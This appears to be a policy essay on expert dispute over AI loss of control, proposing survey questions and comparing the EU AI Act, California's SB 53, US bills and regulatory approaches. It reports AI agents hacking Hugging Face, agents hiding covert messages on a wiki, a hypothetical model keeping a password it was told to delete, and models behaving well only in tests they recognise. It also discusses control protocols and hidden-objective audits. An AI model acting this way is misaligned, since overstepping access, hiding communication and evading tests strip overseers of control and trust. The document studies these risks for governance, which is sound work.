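Most of the surveys have this weakness. LEAP, Saeri and colleagues and AI Impacts mainly asked how likely a harm was, although AI Impacts named loss of control in one version of its question. The UCL team asked about worries. Field asked about parts of the mechanism, but "agree" could mean 55 or 99 percent confidence, and he didn't say how advanced an "advanced" system would be. Rosenberg and colleagues examined both the outcome and the reasons, but their study had only 22 participants and took place more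 than three years ago.

Asking for both a probability and the most likely cause need not take long. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models both questions. The median probability was 10 percent, and almost all the models named loss of control as the cause. These answers are poor evidence about the risk because the models learned from what people have written about it, but a survey of human experts could use the same two questions.

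A better survey would go through the proposed causal chain one link at a time. For each link, experts would assume the earlier links hold and say whether this one can happen before estimating how often it does.

| Link | Can it happen? | If it can, how often? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting goals | Can present training methods produce a model that keeps pursuing an outcome after its task ends? | In what share of leading models released by 2030? |
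| Unintended goals | Can that outcome be one that the developer neither chose nor noticed before release? | In what share of those models? |
| Resistance | Can such a model resist a clear, top-priority order to shut down because obeying would prevent the outcome? | After how many of 100 such orders? |
| Defeating correction | Can it keep its access for a month after its operators try to revoke it? | What is the chance that at least one model does so by 2035? |
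| No recovery | Can it stay out of control for a year, despite the efforts of governments and AI companies? | What is the chance, and how many people would die? |

Each row has two numbers to fill in because, as with fine particles, a combined figure would not show whether an expert doubts that the link can happen or thinks it can but rarely does.

The survey should also ask for the overall probability of loss of control. Half the experts could estimate it before working through the links and half afterwards, which would show whether breaking up the argument changes the estimate. Multiplying the probabilities of the links leaves out other routes to loss of control, such as deliberate release or gradual dependence on AI, so these need their own questions.

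Experts should name the evidence behind each answer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) offers a way to grade that evidence, based on whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, covers enough of it, and applies outside the laboratory. It finds the evidence for loss of control weak so far, but attributes this to immature testing methods and warns against concluding that the risk is low. Experts could also predict the results of planned tests, such as how often next year's models will disobey an unambiguous shutdown order.

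The organisers could measure familiarity by asking each expert to summarise the case for the other side, which is harder than recognising a term. If they questioned the same people every year, they could see whether people become worried after studying AI safety or study it because they were already worried.

AI researchers have no special expertise in the last two links, so the panel should include people who defend computer networks and people who plan for emergencies. If most of the doubt were about whether a system could defeat attempts to correct it, the regulator would learn more from drills in containing a runaway program than from another test of whether models resist shutdown.

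## What do AI rules do about the dispute, and what would the older approaches add?

Governments are writing rules for advanced AI while experts still disagree about whether people could lose control of it. The United Nations panel on AI says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they make important decisions, but AI develops so fast that the evidence may come too late to act on. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, used the same phrase and also warned that early measures may prove unnecessary.

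Waiting may also produce less evidence than policymakers expect, because developers hold most of it. According to the UN panel, AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Medicines and aircraft, by contrast, are independently assessed. The panel still thinks the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". Governments can pay for harder tests, give trusted evaluators access to models' internal workings, and track how models behave after release.

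AI rules use four main tools: they make developers disclose what they know, assess dangers or report incidents, or they let officials stop a model. Legislators often require disclosure with almost no proof of danger, but usually want a good deal of proof before letting officials stop a model.

### Rules in force in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this group. It barely mentions loss of control, but the accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control is one of four risks that every company signing the code must assess.

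A company that follows the code therefore can't leave loss of control out of its assessment just because its experts doubt it can happen. But the company sets its own limit on acceptable risk and judges whether its model stays within that limit. It must allow a margin for uncertainty and send its reasoning to the European Commission.

The code is formally voluntary. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts, but that the Commission will enforce the Act mainly by checking whether signatories keep to the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and it can have a model restricted or withdrawn. No court has yet interpreted that phrase.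 It seems close to the test in *Pfizer*, which required evidence for a suspicion but not proof of the harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. In the text published by Counsel Stack, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from one of a few causes, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a plan for handling such risks and follow it, but the law doesn't let state officials block a model.

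An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how much the wording of reporting rules matters. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how a group of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and how OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki to exchange covert messages. SB 53 requires a developer to report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in would not qualify as loss of control. It might qualify under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The EU's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, so a developer following them would probably have to report the break-in.

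### The bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law on loss of control. In September 2026 senators from both parties discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz's description of the legislation, quoted by Semafor, mentioned biological and nuclear threats but not loss of control. It is easier to agree on threats whose mechanism nobody disputes, but even these talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

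*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by early December: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because developers would need approval before releasing a model.

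The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the clause on evading control. But it would also require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer would have to guess whether a model that briefly escaped a test environment counts.

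The largest developers would also have to hire an independent, government-licensed evaluator to check whether their precautions are good enough. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This brings the expert dispute into every assessment, because two evaluators could agree about all of a model's test results and still reach opposite conclusions if one put the probability of loss of control at 10 percent and the other at 0.1 percent.

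Such evaluations may not be possible yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a similar plan from OpenAI relies on evaluation methods that do not exist. This objection matters especially for the July bill, which would let officials license an evaluator only if they found its methods adequate. Developers would not have to hire an evaluator until at least a year after the first licence, so if none qualified, the duty would never begin.

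The commerce secretary could also suspend a model, including its development or internal use, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a risk can be present long before any harm occurs. On a fair reading, the secretary could act on a disputed mechanism as long as the risk was foreseeable and material, though a judge might read "imminent" more strictly.

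An initial order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse after 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. A court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. This is close to a provisional measure, because the restriction ends unless officials justify it again. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

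Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder for the government to block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of failing to block it.

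There is a case for involving a court, since a government could use a power to ban models against companies it dislikes. But a judge is poorly equipped to decide between two groups of computer scientists. The draft would also reverse the deference that American courts now owe agencies on factual questions, and the government would probably lose where experts are evenly split. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and containment failures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the part that overrides state laws after safety advocates criticized the draft.

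| Rule | Main duty on developers | Can officials stop a model? | Proof needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Assess and reduce the risk; report serious incidents | Yes | A "serious and substantiated concern" to require safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report some incidents | No | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Report any loss of control; the largest must hire a licensed evaluator | Yes, for limited periods | A present or impending risk, supported by adequate evidence |
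| Anthropic's draft | Undergo periodic outside evaluation | Only through a court | A foreseeable, imminent risk, decided without deference |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before release | Yes, by refusing approval | The developer must obtain approval first |

Other proposals differ mainly in when the government would step in. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence.

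### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to act. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and covers any threat to humanity's existence. They also cite the right to life in human rights treaties, which obliges governments to prevent deaths as well as to refrain from killing. They conclude that governments must regulate the risk of extinction from AI, since experts accept that the risk is above zero and extinction is irreversible.

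The status of precaution in international law is contested. In the hormone case, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution had become a general principle. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making it part of customary law.

The argument from the right to life has better support. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had to protect people living near Naples, where criminals had dumped and burned toxic waste for decades. The duty applied even though nobody could say exactly what the pollution had done to any one of them. But the court relied on a general danger that the authorities had long known about. Everyone accepted that burning toxic waste can make people ill, whereas experts dispute the general danger from AI.

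A probability above zero is also too weak a basis for a legal duty, because almost any imagined disaster has one. Druzin and his co-authors would do better to argue that the mechanism is plausible. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, but that opinion doesn't show why it could. Laboratory tests and the break-ins of 2026 are better evidence, though only for the earlier steps of the mechanism. Even if the duty exists, it doesn't determine whether a government should require a report or ban a model.

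### The case against precaution on AI

Critics reply that precaution would mean regulating speculation and losing real benefits. Anthropic made part of this case in a 2024 letter on SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill. The company described catastrophes as "still hypothetical" and wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual disasters instead of prescribing precautions. A commenter quotes the letter under *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a post on the website LessWrong.

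Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for. But a company has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than the company is worth, and if nobody can regain control of an AI system, there may be no court left to award damages. Anthropic has since changed its position. In June 2026 it called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026) and proposed letting governments block dangerous releases (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

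AI's benefits are large, but precaution about loss of control would put only some of them at risk. The UN panel mentions AI that has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease, and AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins. Both are specialised systems, so a rule aimed at highly autonomous general-purpose models need not affect them. Such a rule would, however, affect the AI agents that have helped some chemistry laboratories discover materials more than ten times faster.

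Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, make a stronger objection in their 2025 essay. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be ordinary, for instance by concentrating AI in a few companies. They prefer measures that help in either case, such as better computer security, and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. Their argument counts against licensing and bans, but not against inspections or incident reports, which reduce that uncertainty.

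### Evidence-based or evidence-seeking?

Many opponents of SB 1047 asked for "evidence-based" policy, usually meaning that legislators should wait until researchers had demonstrated a harm. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought it was not informed by an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that this standard favours whoever controls the research, as it favoured the tobacco companies. The three researchers therefore want "evidence-seeking" policy, which makes producing evidence the first aim of regulation. They list 15 ways to do this, including model registration, independent assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. None of these requires the regulator to decide whether loss of control is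 possible.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defend evidence-based policy but also want governments to help produce evidence faster. People who doubt the mechanism have good reason to support this, since if they are right, inspectors with full access should find little to worry about.

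Voluntary disclosure will not be enough. In a September 2026 letter to senators, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories complain that companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and call for mandatory, independent audits. They favor stricter rules, but the UN panel's findings support them on this point. The White House has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford.

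Collecting evidence also achieves little unless somebody acts on it. LawAI warned in comments on a draft AI policy report commissioned by California that a law needs built-in ways to add obligations when a danger grows and drop them when it proves unfounded. The institute expected legislators to leave these provisions out unless someone championed them. A rule for gathering evidence also doesn't tell officials what to do about a model that is ready for release now.

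### One release, five approaches

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can run a software project for two weeks without supervision, using its own accounts on rented computers. In 300 tests, staff plainly ordered it to stop, and it stopped every time. In an earlier round with vaguer orders, it twice kept a copy of a password it had been told to delete. Half the outside experts think it misunderstood, and the other half think it was protecting its task. A rival expects to release a similar model in three months.

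| Approach | What the regulator does | What would relax the rule | What would tighten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-style precaution | Allows only short tasks on accounts that customers control, with a review in six months | Independent testers trace the kept passwords to vague orders | The model keeps a password after a clear order |
| US significant-risk test | Sets rules against hacking but allows the release | New evidence that hacking is rare and minor | Proof that serious loss of control is more likely than not |
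| Default assumption | Assumes the model will resist correction until the developer shows that safeguards would hold | Safeguards stop a model that testers have told to escape | The model gets past them |
| Graded containment | Starts on isolated computers and widens access in stages | Clean results at each stage | A failure at any stage |
| Triggers set in advance | Allows the release, with an agreed response to named findings | The agreed tests stay negative until a set date | A named finding occurs |

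Under EU-style precaution, the regulator would first ask whether the suspicion was more than conjecture. The kept passwords are observed evidence about a disputed step, so the regulator could probably act. A complete ban would be hard to defend as proportionate while a narrower restriction was available. The comparison with virginiamycin fails because access to the evidence differs. In *Pfizer*, the company, the Danish authorities and the expert committee could all argue over the same studies. Here the developer ran the tests and holds the records, so a regulator without a right to inspect them could not carry out the thorough assessment the court required.

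The *Benzene* test would give the regulator less basis for acting. Since experts are evenly split over two kept passwords, the regulator could not show that a serious loss of control was more likely than not. It could probably prove a smaller danger, such as models breaking into other people's computers, because that has already happened. With benzene, the agency could at least use data on heavily exposed workers to estimate the effect of lower exposure. AI has no equivalent of a dose, so a regulator has no known curve for extrapolating from past incidents with weaker models to the risk from a stronger one.

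Under a default assumption, the regulator would assume that a model this autonomous might resist correction, as the EPA assumes that a carcinogen has no safe dose, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards would hold anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues proposed a way to test such safeguards in *AI Control* (2023). Testers try to make a model do harm, and the developer's monitoring has to catch it. This approach is promising because the test doesn't depend on whether the model would ever misbehave on its own, so believers and sceptics could accept the same result, provided that the testers can get the model to try as hard and as cleverly as it can.

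The regulator would also have to decide which models the assumption covers. Legislators mostly set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. LawAI points out that better methods can make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could exempt models that proved harmless but not add dangerous ones.

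Graded containment would follow Asilomar, where biologists matched precautions to the estimated danger. The model might first run on isolated computers, then inside the company under constant monitoring, then with a few customers. Each stage would produce evidence for the next. The regulator could also copy the polyoma experiment and test a harmful stand-in. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed.

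But a virus can't tell that it is in a laboratory, and an AI model sometimes can. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without failing, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below $3/n$. For 300 tests, that is 1 percent. Now suppose the model recognises a share $r$ of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the rest are informative, so the bound becomes

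$$\frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

If the model recognises 90 percent of the tests, only 30 of the 300 clean results count as evidence about real use, where the failure rate could be as high as 10 percent. Adding tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work would help much more than adding more of the same kind, which would help only slowly.

Containment can also fail through human error, as it did when a configuration mistake connected Anthropic's models to the internet. Asilomar's weakened bacteria partly guarded against such errors. Developers can similarly limit a model's access, but customers want this model because it can work alone on real systems.

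If people agree on triggers in advance, they can postpone the dispute. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model shows a specified ability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place or else delay. In this case, the agreement might be that if the model, running on a closed network, keeps its access for a day after staff try to revoke it, the developer withdraws the model until independent testers approve a remedy. Sceptics can accept this because they expect it to cost little. Someone who gives the finding a 1 percent chance expects a €20 million delay to cost €0.2 million on average. Believers get a response that is agreed before any crisis.

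The trigger has to bind the developer and be something that testers can observe before serious harm occurs, so "the model has escaped" would be useless. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on risk and not to develop or release models that would exceed them. The UN panel notes that developers still define such limits themselves, without external verification. Competition also makes the limits fragile, and when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without legal requirements, companies could have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published plan, but the developer may rewrite the plan if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

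All five approaches have a problem if the rival's model would cause some of the harm anyway. In the worked example on split opinion, a restriction costing 20 prevented 700 of harm, so it was worthwhile at any credence above 2.9 percent. If the rival would cause half of that harm anyway, the restriction prevents only 350, and the break-even credence rises to 5.7 percent. That is above the experts' mean estimate of 4 percent, so the regulator should no longer restrict. A rule that covers every company selling in a large market avoids much of this problem, but it doesn't bind developers who sell elsewhere. Few chemical regulators had this problem, because a foreign factory that kept using benzene did not endanger workers at home. In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for AI development to slow down, and LawAI has proposed a deal with China on the pace of development.
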